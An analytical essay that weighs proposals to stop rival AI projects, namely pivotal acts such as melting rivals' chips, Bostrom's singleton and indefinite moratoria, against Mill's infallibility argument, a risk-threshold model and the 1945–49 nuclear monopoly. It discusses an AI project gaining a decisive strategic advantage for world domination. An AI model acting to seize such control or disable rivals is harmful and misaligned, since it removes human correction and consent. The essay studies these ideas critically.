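# Pivotal Acts, Singletons and Indefinite Moratoria: How Sure Must One Be to Stop Every Rival AI Project?

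## Mill's infallibility argument and the suppression of rival AI projects

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI pursue what its makers or users intend. Current alignment methods are imperfect, and some researchers expect that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. If they are right, one careless project is enough to cause this, even if all the others are careful.

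Some writers conclude that, since nobody can tell in advance which AI project will be careless, the safe course is to stop all of them. Their proposals come in three kinds. A pivotal act is a single action, usually by one project using a powerful AI, that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. The standard example is stopping all other AGI projects, for instance by melting the chips they run on. A singleton, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which could forbid dangerous AI everywhere. An indefinite moratorium is a halt with no end date, which lasts until the world meets some stated condition or those in charge of it agree to lift it.

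Under each of these, a few people or governments settle a question for everyone else. They may be right, but the people they stop usually disagree with them about the danger, and stopping those people can also remove the means of finding out who was right. Mill made the classic argument against settling questions this way more than 150 years ago, though he was writing about opinions.

### The argument of *On Liberty*

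The second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) defends free discussion. Mill is less concerned with tyrants than with a hypothetical government that is entirely at one with its people and coerces anyone only in agreement with them. He argues that even this government has no right to silence an opinion. If all mankind but one agreed, they would have no more right to silence that person than that person would have to silence them.

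The core of the case goes like this:

1. An opinion that some authority wants to suppress may be true.
2. The people who want to suppress it deny this, but they can be wrong.
3. By suppressing it they decide the question for everybody, and deprive everybody else of the means of judging.
4. They therefore treat their own certainty as though it were absolute certainty, which only an infallible judge could do.

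Mill therefore holds that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility." He clarifies that he objects to undertaking "to decide that question for others" without letting them hear the other side, not to feeling sure of a doctrine. An official who bans a pamphlet assumes infallibility in this sense even if he is only mildly worried, while a zealot who debates all comers does not. Suppression also harms the suppressors. In Mill's view, Geoffrey Scarre writes in *Fallible Infallibility*, an essay on William Gladstone's quarrel with the Vatican over papal authority, people who thought they could not be wrong "put themselves beyond the reach of corrective argument."

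Mill gives three further grounds for free discussion that hold even when the silenced opinion is mistaken. An error often contains part of the truth, a truth that nobody contests becomes a prejudice, and people eventually forget its meaning. The point about partial truth is somewhat relevant to AI, since a laboratory that is wrong about the danger may still be right about a technique. The other two concern how people hold their beliefs and have little to do with stopping a laboratory.

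Mill argues that everyone admits to being fallible in general, but almost nobody takes precautions against being wrong in a particular case. People who distrust their own judgment rely on that of "the world", by which they mean the party, sect, church or class they happen to belong to. Mill remarks that the same causes that make a man a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist in Peking. The staff of an AI project who all believe that their rivals are reckless are in a similar position. Their agreement is weak evidence, because most people who thought otherwise would not have joined.

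Of Mill's historical cases, the one closest to the AI proposals is that of Marcus Aurelius. The emperor was, on Mill's account, as well qualified to judge as any ruler has ever been: humane, learned, and an absolute monarch with no need to flatter anyone. He saw a society in deplorable condition, held together by reverence for the old gods. Christianity openly aimed at dissolving that bond, and he could not see what would replace it. So he authorised the persecution of the Christians from a sense of duty, in order to prevent a collapse. Mill thinks this one of the most tragic facts in history, and advises anyone tempted to do likewise to abstain unless they think themselves wiser and better than Marcus Aurelius. The example has force because the emperor's motive was neither greed nor cruelty. He was trying to avert a catastrophe, which is also what the advocates of a pivotal act or a moratorium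 are trying to do. (It proves less than Mill would like, of course. That one good man was wrong about one catastrophe does not show that the next warning is false.)

Mill also calls it a pleasant falsehood that truth always wins in the end. He says the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He argues that persecution has succeeded except where the heretics were too strong to persecute effectively. The only advantage he grants truth is that over the ages people will usually rediscover it, until it reappears in circumstances that let it survive. This matters for any scheme intended to be permanent, because suppression by an ordinary state lapses sooner or later, with a new ruler or a lost war, and the suppressed idea gets another chance. Suppression by a world government with superintelligent enforcement might never lapse. The result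 is usually called lock-in, a state of affairs that later generations can no longer change.

### The objection that governments must act

Mill states the obvious reply to his argument well. His opponents would say that forbidding an error assumes no more infallibility than anything else a public authority does on its own judgment. Governments have imposed bad taxes and fought unjust wars, but nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. People have judgment so that they can use it. If the possibility of error were a reason never to act, we would have to neglect all our interests and duties, and an objection that applies to all conduct can't rule out any particular act. Absolute certainty does not exist, but there is "assurance sufficient for the purposes of human life." On this view, it is cowardice rather than modesty to let a doctrine spread when one is sure, after careful thought,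 that it will harm mankind.

A defender of stopping rival AI projects could adopt this passage almost word for word. Mill answers that someone who suppresses an opinion assumes much more than a government that taxes or wages war. Presuming that an opinion is true because everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has is different from "assuming its truth for the purpose of not permitting its refutation." Mill holds that we are entitled to act on an opinion only if people are free to contradict it.

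This answer rests on Mill's theory of how people come to be right. He thinks that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge a matter that is not self-evident, and that the hundredth is only comparatively better. If opinion and conduct are still fairly rational on the whole, he thinks this is because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience together. Experience is not enough alone, because people usually have to argue about what the facts show. In his view, even our best-grounded beliefs have no protection except a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded. He notes that even the Catholic Church, which he considers the most intolerant of churches, hears a devil's advocate before it declares anyone a saint.

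A commentary on the Victorian Web, a site devoted to nineteenth-century Britain, separates Mill's infallibility argument into two. The argument from error is that the opinion we suppress may turn out to be true. The argument from assurance is that fallible people have no good grounds for confidence in a belief that nobody is free to attack. An AI planner can answer the argument from error with a number, by saying, for example, that there is a one in ten chance of being wrong and that the stakes justify taking it. The argument from assurance challenges that estimate. If it comes from a group that has shut out its critics, or has worked in secret so that critics never heard of the plan, then the group does not know that the chance is one in ten.

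On Mill's answer, a government may act, even forcibly, on a belief that many people dispute, so long as they remain free to dispute it. It could therefore halt the training of large AI systems if it left all critics free to publish, organise and vote against the halt, just as it can tax people who oppose the tax. A secret project that disables its rivals overnight differs because the people best placed to find the flaw in its reasoning never had a chance to examine it.

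Mill argues that suppressing an opinion as harmful, rather than false, still assumes infallibility. Many of his contemporaries defended certain beliefs as indispensable to society, whether or not they were true, and thought that a government needed something less than infallibility to protect them. Mill replies that the usefulness of an opinion is as disputable as its truth and needs just as much discussion, and that whether a belief is true is part of whether it is useful. The same reasoning applies to an AI project that wants to stop its rivals because of the harm that would follow if they acted on their theories of alignment. That harm follows only if the theories are wrong, so the project is judging them even if it says it takes no view on whether they are correct.

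### Stephen's reply

The lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen made the fullest Victorian attack on Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). Stephen thought the infallibility argument was a bad inference, because a ruler can silence an opinion without holding it to be false. The ruler may think it true but harmful, or may have no idea whether it is true and judge only that a public quarrel about it would be dangerous. He gave the example of Henry VIII and Elizabeth I, who silenced both Catholics and Puritans because they thought unlimited religious controversy would lead to civil war, without claiming to be infallible in theology. Stephen was not convinced that they were wrong.

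This fits Stephen's general view of liberty, which he valued for its effects and not for its own sake. He drew a comparison with plumbing, where the right size and place for a hole in a water pipe depend on the water, the pipe and the purpose of the supply. Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993), the foreword to a modern edition, quotes his alternative to Mill's simple principle, which was to weigh "the advantages and disadvantages of compulsion and liberty respectively in particular cases." Henry Sidgwick, in *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), criticised much of the book, including its wilful paradoxes. But he was a utilitarian himself, and he thought Stephen had found the right arguments against *On Liberty*, where Mill seemed to forget the limits of the utilitarian method and to lay down absolute practical rules.

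Stephen is right about the logic. People act on probabilities all the time without claiming to be infallible, sometimes against other people. A harbour master who quarantines a ship because he thinks there is a one in five chance it carries plague is claiming only that this risk is too high. The case against suppressing rival AI projects would therefore fail if it rested entirely on the charge that the suppressor assumes its own infallibility.

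Mill's point about usefulness still holds, though. Whether religious controversy would have brought civil war to England was an open question, and the Tudors had silenced some of the people best able to contest the official answer. Stephen shows that the suppressor need not claim certainty, but not how the suppressor could arrive at a reliable probability or how anyone would later discover that it had been wrong. These two problems are the parts of the infallibility argument that apply to AI, and both are matters of degree, since a plan can be more or less open to challenge beforehand and more or less reversible afterwards.

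### Why building an AI is not like holding an opinion

The comparison so far between AI projects and heretics is plainly unfair in one respect to the people who want to stop these projects. A heretic only expresses an opinion, while an AI project builds something that may hurt people who had no part in it.

Mill himself says at the start of his third chapter that nobody pretends actions should be as free as opinions. Even an opinion loses its protection when someone voices it in circumstances that make it an incitement. The claim that corn-dealers starve the poor should be left alone in the press, but the law may punish a speaker who makes it to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house. Acts that harm others without justifiable cause may be controlled, and in the more serious cases must be. In his fourth chapter, Mill adds that the harm need not be certain, since a "definite risk of damage"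 to the public is enough to take a case out of the province of liberty and into that of morality or law.

Mill's defence of liberty does not include a right to build a superintelligence, because the freedom of action he defends is the freedom to act at one's own risk. In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* he considers a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the bystander should warn him and let him choose, because only he can judge whether the crossing is worth the danger to himself. That reason does not apply to a project that builds a superintelligence, which exposes everyone to the danger. Defenders of a halt therefore say, with some justice, that the builders too are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it.

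In the same chapter, Mill also gives the other side some support. He argues that damage, or the probability of damage, can justify interference but does not always do so. Whoever succeeds in a crowded profession or a competitive examination hurts the losers, and society rightly protects them only against fraud, treachery and force. By Mill's standard, then, a state or company has no case for disabling a rival's AI just because the rival is about to win, and it would itself be the one using force. It needs to show a danger to third parties and to separate that danger from its own dislike of coming second, which will be hard in practice.

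Mill worried more about governments preventing crimes than about their punishing them. He accepted that a government may take precautions against crimes nobody has yet committed, and that even a private person may step in on seeing someone "evidently preparing to commit a crime." But he thought almost any freedom makes some crime easier, so a government looking for a pretext will always find one. He argued that the state could rightly ban poison if people used it only for murder, but a ban would also prevent its innocent uses. He therefore preferred a warning label and a register in which the seller records the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity, and the stated purpose. This hinders honest buyers little and makes poisoners easier to trace. Like poison, AI seems to have many innocent uses, since the same chips and much of the same research serve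 medicine and ordinary business. A rival laboratory would also deny that it is "evidently preparing" a catastrophe.

The part of Mill's argument that carries over from opinions to AI is his worry about closing off correction. He explicitly extends this worry to conduct in his third chapter, which says that human fallibility, and the value of diversity while people remain fallible, apply to "men's modes of action, not less than to their opinions." He argues that there should be "different experiments of living" as well as different opinions, and that people should learn the worth of different ways of life by trying them. A world that permits only one AI project, or one plan for the long-run future, runs only one experiment, so if the plan is poor, people have nothing to compare it with. The three kinds of proposal differ a good deal in this respect. A moratorium stops some of the experience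 from which people might learn but leaves discussion alone, while a singleton could stop both.

Mill requires that experiments in living stop short of injury to others, and this condition makes them useful. The experimenter suffers most of the harm from a failure, while the neighbours watch and learn from it. If a failed experiment with superintelligence kills everyone, nobody is left to learn, so extinction prevents correction more completely than any censor ever has. Someone who cares about keeping errors correctable, as Mill did, may therefore have a reason to stop an AI project as well as a reason to distrust whoever stops it. Mill's principles don't settle which reason is weightier, because that depends on how likely each kind of disaster is.

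### A threshold, as an illustration

A simple model makes the comparison explicit. Let *p* be the chance that rivals left alone cause a catastrophe, and *s* the chance that an attempt to suppress them works. Suppose that if the attempt fails, the rivals go on as before. Let *c* be the chance that the attempt itself causes an equally bad catastrophe, for example by starting a great war or relying on an AI that turns out to be misaligned.

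Leaving the rivals alone carries a risk of *p*. Suppressing them carries a risk of *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)*p*. That is the chance that the attempt brings disaster, plus the chance that it brings none, fails to stop the rivals, and the rivals then bring disaster anyway. Suppression is better when its total is below *p*, which rearranges to

*p* > *c* / [1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)]

With *c* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.2 / 0.6, or 33%. If *s* is 0.1 instead, it is 0.2 / 0.28, or 71%. An equivalent rule, which is quicker to use, is that the odds of catastrophe from the rivals must exceed the odds of catastrophe from the attempt, divided by *s*. A *c* of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, and dividing by 0.5 gives 1 to 2, or 33%.

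| Chance that suppression causes a catastrophe (*c*) | Threshold for *p* if *s* = 0.1 | Threshold for *p* if *s* = 0.5 | Threshold for *p* if *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 10% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 33% | 22% |
| 0.4 | 87% | 57% | 43% |

Nobody has measured these quantities, and the figures only show how they interact. They do support Stephen on one point. The threshold stays below 100% for any plan that has some chance of working and is not itself bound to end in catastrophe, so the planner never needs to be certain that the rivals are dangerous. With a safe and effective method, a 6% risk would be enough.

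Self-doubt can also change the decision. Suppose someone puts *p* at 90% but thinks there is an even chance that their reasoning is unsound, in which case they would put it at 10%. Their overall estimate is then 50%, which is still above the 33% threshold. Now suppose they also doubt the plan, perhaps because secret operations against many well-defended targets seldom go as intended, and cut *s* from 0.5 to 0.1. The threshold rises to 71%, and the case for acting fails even though their view of the rivals has not changed. Doubt about *p* can strengthen or weaken the case, since a planner may have set it too low. Doubt about one's own competence lowers *s* and raises *c*, and both changes raise the threshold. In practice, people who argue for drastic action spend most of their effort on *p*, but the table suggests that *s* and *c* often deserve more attention.

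The model makes suppression look better than it should, because it leaves out how a failed attempt would probably change the rivals' behavior. They might speed up, hide their work or retaliate. The model also treats a bad world government and extinction as equally bad. A bad world government that people might one day overthrow is arguably less bad than extinction, though one they could never overthrow might be no better.

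The formula also has two larger omissions, whatever numbers are used. It ignores consent, so it gives the same answer whether most of the world's governments have debated and approved the plan or a dozen engineers have agreed on it among themselves. Most people would think that this makes a difference. It also compares suppression only with leaving the rivals alone, and suppression can be better than doing nothing but worse than an option between the two. Mill's poison register is one such option, and others include inspections, reporting duties, liability for damage and persuasion.

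### Four questions for each proposal

Proposals to stop rival AI projects range from sabotage to treaties, so each needs to be judged separately. The argument between Mill and Stephen suggests four questions for comparing the proposals.

1. *What must its proponents believe?* A high estimate of the danger is never sufficient. A pivotal act, for instance, also requires that one project can align a very powerful AI before its rivals build theirs, and that the AI can do the job without doing something worse.
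2. *How firmly must they believe it?* Stephen is right that certainty is unnecessary, but the confidence required rises steeply when the method is dangerous or unlikely to work. Several beliefs that must all be true together are also less probable than any one of them.
3. *Whom do they consult?* This covers consent, which the threshold leaves out. It covers the quality of the evidence too, since by Mill's reasoning an estimate that has never met its critics deserves little trust.
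4. *Can anyone undo the error?* A treaty that states can leave, and a halt that a legislature can repeal, allow for the possibility that their authors were wrong. An agency that nobody can remove makes no such allowance, and its founders would have to be right the first time.

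## Bostrom's singleton and the American nuclear monopoly

The singleton is the broadest of the three kinds of proposal. Nick Bostrom introduced the term to describe possible futures, without proposing that anyone build a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) borrows the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. The agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

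This leaves open who rules and how. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also uses "agency" very loosely. If all advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, he would count them together as one agency. He would say the same of a moral code that told its followers to favour one another, if enough people followed it and could catch cheats. Outsiders would then have a selfish reason to join, until everybody had. A singleton need not interfere much. A machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leave people to pursue their own aims as they do in a liberal democracy.

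All of these can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. Having one word for them is useful, but the word is so broad that someone can defend "a singleton" by describing the world republic and then wrongly apply the defence to something much closer to the dictatorship.

### The case for and against

Bostrom lists four problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. Arms races could end in enormous destruction, and they are costly even without a war. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, a race to colonise space could use up shared resources. A single state, elite group or individual might gain a decisive technology and use it to harm or dispossess the rest of humanity, whereas a singleton set up beforehand could divide the benefits more equally. Evolutionary pressure may not keep favouring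 what people value, and a singleton could change what that pressure rewards.

The third argument is a little odd because, as Bostrom points out, the privileged group in it might itself become a singleton. He is arguing for one kind of singleton as protection against another, so much depends on which kind arrives first.

Bostrom's main argument against a singleton is that it may turn out bad. States turn bad too, but when a singleton does, so does a whole civilisation. In his account, when a single state today stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors overtake it and other states may intervene. Some of its people emigrate, technology comes in from abroad, and the sight of more flourishing societies encourages reformers or revolutionaries. None of this would help the subjects of a bad singleton, since there would be no societies outside it.

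This is close to Mill's reason for keeping rival opinions alive, applied to whole societies. A government that has never had to compete with another is like a doctrine that nobody may contradict, and its rulers could be sincerely mistaken about how well they govern. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce this risk by deliberately maintaining a variety of societies within itself. That would help correct errors in farming or schooling, say, but probably not in the singleton's own aims, because the variety would exist only with its permission.

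This is worse if the singleton is permanent. Bostrom thinks that a singleton with good enough surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could be stable forever. He doesn't claim that every singleton would be, and a loose world federation presumably would not. But most of the features that would make a singleton good at suppressing dangerous AI would also make it hard to remove.

### A prediction and a recommendation

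Bostrom also proposes the "singleton hypothesis", that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He regards it as an open question but thinks it more likely true than not. His main evidence is a long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international organisations. The trend is real but has not been smooth. The United Nations has grown from 51 members at its founding to 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

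This is a forecast rather than advice, and a person can expect a singleton and still dread it. Bostrom says that if the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, enlightened resistance may make a singleton less likely. He also warns that creating one by force when opponents have significant power could be damaging and risky, and that preventing one by force could be too.

The forecast easily turns into a recommendation, because someone who believes that one agency will end up in charge anyway may conclude that it had better be their own. That conclusion needs three further premises, none of which the historical trend supports: that the outcome will come soon, that their side would rule better than the likely alternatives, and that trying to get there first will not itself cause a disaster.

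### From a decisive lead to a singleton

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a more specific route, in which the project that builds the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. He then asks whether the project would use that advantage to form a singleton. His test case is the United States, which was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949.

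The United States did not take over the world, and Bostrom offers several reasons why human groups hold back. One is that people rarely try to maximise power whatever the risk. *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article based on that chapter, explains that few people would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and that a state will hardly ever risk all its territory to gain a tenth more. Bostrom also mentions confusion and uncertainty, and the difficulty of holding a conspiracy together when its members must fear being "overthrown by some smaller coalition of insiders." His last reasons are the expense of a takeover and the moral objection to killing very large numbers of people.

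He argues that these restraints might be absent with AI. A superintelligent system could be a single agent with no factions, and it might accept gambles that people would refuse. Shulman (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, argued that if AI progress became very fast, a lead as long as the one between the first nuclear powers would let the leader secure a monopoly, with far less spending and loss of life than the United States would have needed to keep its nuclear monopoly.

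If this is right, it removes the most obvious objection to world domination, the killing, but not the objection about error. A state that could disarm everyone else without bloodshed might still be wrong about what to do next. It might also be more likely to act on a mistake, because it would lack the reason to hesitate that the horror of nuclear war gave American leaders, whether or not their judgment was sound.

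A lead in AI might not be decisive against nuclear-armed states, though some current plans for a national lead assume it would be. The summary of Luisa Rodriguez's podcast interview with Sam Winter-Levy and a colleague calls dominance a "massive, unlikely gamble" even for a country whose AI gave it a 95% effective first strike. Such a strike against an arsenal of 1,000 warheads would leave 50.

### The urn of inventions

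Bostrom returned to the subject in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. No one has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care or wisdom.

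Bostrom's example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but physicists in 1933 could not have known that bombs would require them. If bombs had been that easy to make, governments could hardly have banned glass and batteries, and one of the millions of people able to destroy a city would have done so.

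The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features:

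- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers four remedies. He argues that stopping all technological development would itself be close to a catastrophe and that changing everyone's motives is unrealistic. This leaves extremely effective policing within states and strong governance above them. He illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, an AI monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person per year, he estimates, covering the whole world would take less than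 1% of global output.

The second remedy, a global authority, returns to the idea of a singleton. Bostrom does not require the authority to be legitimate. For the purposes of this argument, he writes, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

He also argues against waiting until a black ball appears. Treaties can take decades and a surveillance system many years, but the warning might last only days. He suggests building the system early and leaving most of it switched off. He accepts that this would be a form of "turnkey totalitarianism" and proposes safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before it can operate.

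All this depends on the hypothesis being true, which Bostrom leaves open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says the case for surveillance and global governance strengthens roughly in proportion to the hypothesis's probability, but he doesn't judge whether they would be desirable overall. One drawback he names is a "single point of failure". If a pernicious ideology captured a world government, the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way.

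The argument also fits AI imperfectly. Bostrom defends policing acts that a very large supermajority condemns, such as blowing up a city, and no such majority yet condemns building advanced AI. In a note, he treats a race to superintelligence as a different kind of vulnerability, where a few powerful actors have strong incentives to take risks at everyone's expense. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless. That is a much stronger reason for binding agreements among a handful of states and companies than for making everyone wear a camera.

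### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson, whose model Bostrom had used in 2005, responded to an early version of the paper. Hanson's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) praises Bostrom as a careful thinker but objects that he says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger governance. Bostrom's reason is that these downsides are already well known. Hanson replies that the upsides are too, and that anyone who looks for new and distant benefits of central control should look equally hard for new and distant harms.

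Hanson also doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, which is the fear behind the paper. He had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had looked at the lethality of weapons over time and found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

More generally, Hanson worries that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme but unlikely scenarios call for more government and others for less, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. Existing institutions may handle such scenarios especially badly, and he cites the poor response to extreme predictions about nanotechnology. He would rather prioritize improving governance, so that people get more of its benefits without suffering from its failures.

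The published paper contains a partial answer, though Bostrom does not present it as a reply to Hanson. He writes that his silence about the opposing arguments should not suggest that they are weak, and that any overall judgment would have to include them. He in effect concedes Hanson's point about balance, but he does not weigh the arguments himself. The missing trend seems less damaging, because Bostrom claims that a new invention could be unlike all the earlier ones, and the lack of a trend so far would not rule that out. But this also makes his hypothesis very hard to test, so it is difficult to see how anyone could become confident enough in it to justify a permanent world authority.

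### The Baruch Plan

The closest these ideas have come to a real trial was between 1945 and 1949. Dialogue Review describes two options for the United States. It could threaten the Soviet Union with atomic attack before the Soviets had their own bomb, and carry out the threat if necessary, or it could use its monopoly to bring about international control.

It tried a version of the second. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, completed a plan drawn up by consultants including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate at the United Nations, and Baruch made the plan tougher. He presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

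Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, starting with uranium and thorium, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives, so that it would always know more than anyone trying to cheat. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the system was working and punishments were in place. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment for a violation.

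The Authority would have been a singleton only in atomic energy. It would have had no say over taxes or borders, and states would have kept their armies. Within its field, it would have had something like Bostrom's first power, since its job was to detect and stop any rival.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Neither side changed its position much after that. In late December the commission approved its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the plan then failed because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

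Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure overdetermined, meaning that any of several causes would probably have been enough. One was that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans gave up little until later and could walk away once they had the information. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, their uranium supplies and the secrecy of their research, and that his government was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Another was that any inspection scheme open enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

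The third cause was that neither government wanted the agreement enough. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the US administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda, and that the Soviets also saw the talks as propaganda. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

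### Russell and von Neumann

If Stalin would not agree, the remaining option was to force him. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued for something like this in articles and in the House of Lords from autumn 1945 until at least early 1948. Exactly what he was advocating is still in dispute.

Ray Perkins (1994) distinguishes unconditional advocates of preventive war, who hold that the West ought to attack the Soviet Union now or soon, from conditional advocates, who hold that it ought to attack unless the Soviets agree, under threat, to international control of atomic energy. He places Russell in the second group. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* (2002), rejects the label and says that Russell proposed a conditional threat of war, meant to prevent war. The disagreement is mostly about words,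 since on either account Russell hoped that the Soviets would give way and did not want a war for its own sake.

But the condition is less reassuring than it seems. If Gromyko was right about Stalin, the Soviets would have refused, and the West would have had to fight or admit that it was bluffing. Anyone who sincerely makes such a threat has to be ready to fight the war, and should count much of the war's harm as a harm of the policy.

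Russell made the record harder to interpret. Blitz finds that he at first restated his old views accurately but later got them wrong, which gave the impression that he had something to hide. Some evidence against him is also weaker than it looks. The Russell scholar Andrew Bone describes how the Cambridge University Labour Club, of which Russell was president, voted 28 to 8 in November 1950 to condemn his recent statements on "the desirability of a preventive war". The vote shows how some students understood remarks he made on an American lecture tour that year, but it came more than a year after the first Soviet test, so it is weak evidence of what he had proposed during the monopoly.

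Russell urged haste because he thought the chance would soon be gone. In an October 1947 lecture in Amsterdam, reported by the news agency NZPA, he said that a war fought after Russia had a stockpile of atomic bombs would finish western Europe. Russian troops would occupy the western part of the continent, the Americans would bomb it, and the Russians would bomb Britain.

John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory and worked on the atomic bomb, seems to have wanted a surprise attack with no ultimatum. His best-known remark on this is "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a review of William Poundstone's book of that name, says that *Life* magazine printed it in 1950. But the magazine's long obituary of him, Blair's *Passing of a Great Mind*, appeared in 1957, and writers may have confused the date of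 the remark with the date of its publication. If he did say it in 1950, the American monopoly was already over, and he was proposing to attack a country that had tested its own bomb. In any case, a quip is weak evidence of a considered view. In a signed 1955 essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann warned that by 1980 the globe would be "dangerously small" for the explosive power available, and its political units dangerously unstable.

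### The four questions applied to the monopoly

Baruch's supporters had to believe that Stalin would accept inspection, and most of the evidence now suggests he would not have. The advocates of force had to believe that a Soviet bomb would probably lead to a much worse war later, that the United States could win the earlier one, and that it could then stop everyone else from building bombs. The second belief was doubtful. Zaidi and Dafoe put the number of atomic bombs at fewer than 20 in 1947, and the Soviet Union had recently survived losing a large part of its territory and industry to Germany. The third belief was even more doubtful. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, so defeating the Soviet Union would not have been enough without a lasting authority to police the rest of the world. Russell, who wanted a world government, did recognize this.

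American officials also badly underestimated the Soviet programme. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet industry with American industry was like comparing an oxcart with an automobile. The Soviets tested a bomb the next year. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that some senior officials refused to believe it even after aircraft had collected radioactive samples from the explosion. However, two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

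Overestimating how long the monopoly would last made officials less inclined to strike. They saw no hurry to use the monopoly or to bargain it away. Had they believed Bush and Conant, they might have tried harder for an agreement, or listened more closely to the people who wanted to strike.

*How firmly did they have to believe it?* The threshold worked out earlier treats the two disasters as equally bad, which doesn't fit here, because the best argument for striking early was that the war would be smaller. There were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. Suppose that a later war would do ten times as much harm as a preventive one, and that striking makes the preventive war certain. Let *p* be the chance of the later war if nobody strikes, and *s* the chance that striking removes that danger for good. Taking the preventive war as one unit of harm, striking costs 1 + 10(1 − *s*)*p* and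 waiting costs 10*p*. Striking does less harm only if

*p* > 1 / (10*s*)

If *s* is 0.5, a 20% chance of the later war would be enough. If *s* is 0.2, the chance would have to be 50%, and if *s* is 0.1, the later war would have to be certain. These numbers are invented, but they show that the arithmetic behind von Neumann's position was not absurd. His position depended on a high value of *s*, though, and there was little reason to think *s* was high, given the small stockpile and the number of countries able to build a bomb.

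The sum also treats deaths that someone deliberately causes as equal to deaths that might happen later. Many people would reject that and ask for far stronger evidence before killing millions of people in a country that had not attacked.

*Whom did they consult?* Baruch put his plan to a commission of twelve countries and invited criticism and rival plans. This was better than secrecy, but the Soviet Union, the country the plan most needed to bind, did not consent, and the American negotiators were barely willing to change the main terms. Russell argued in public, where anyone could answer him. A surprise attack could not have been debated in public beforehand, because announcing it would have removed the surprise. Ordinary Soviet citizens had no say in any of these plans or under Stalin.

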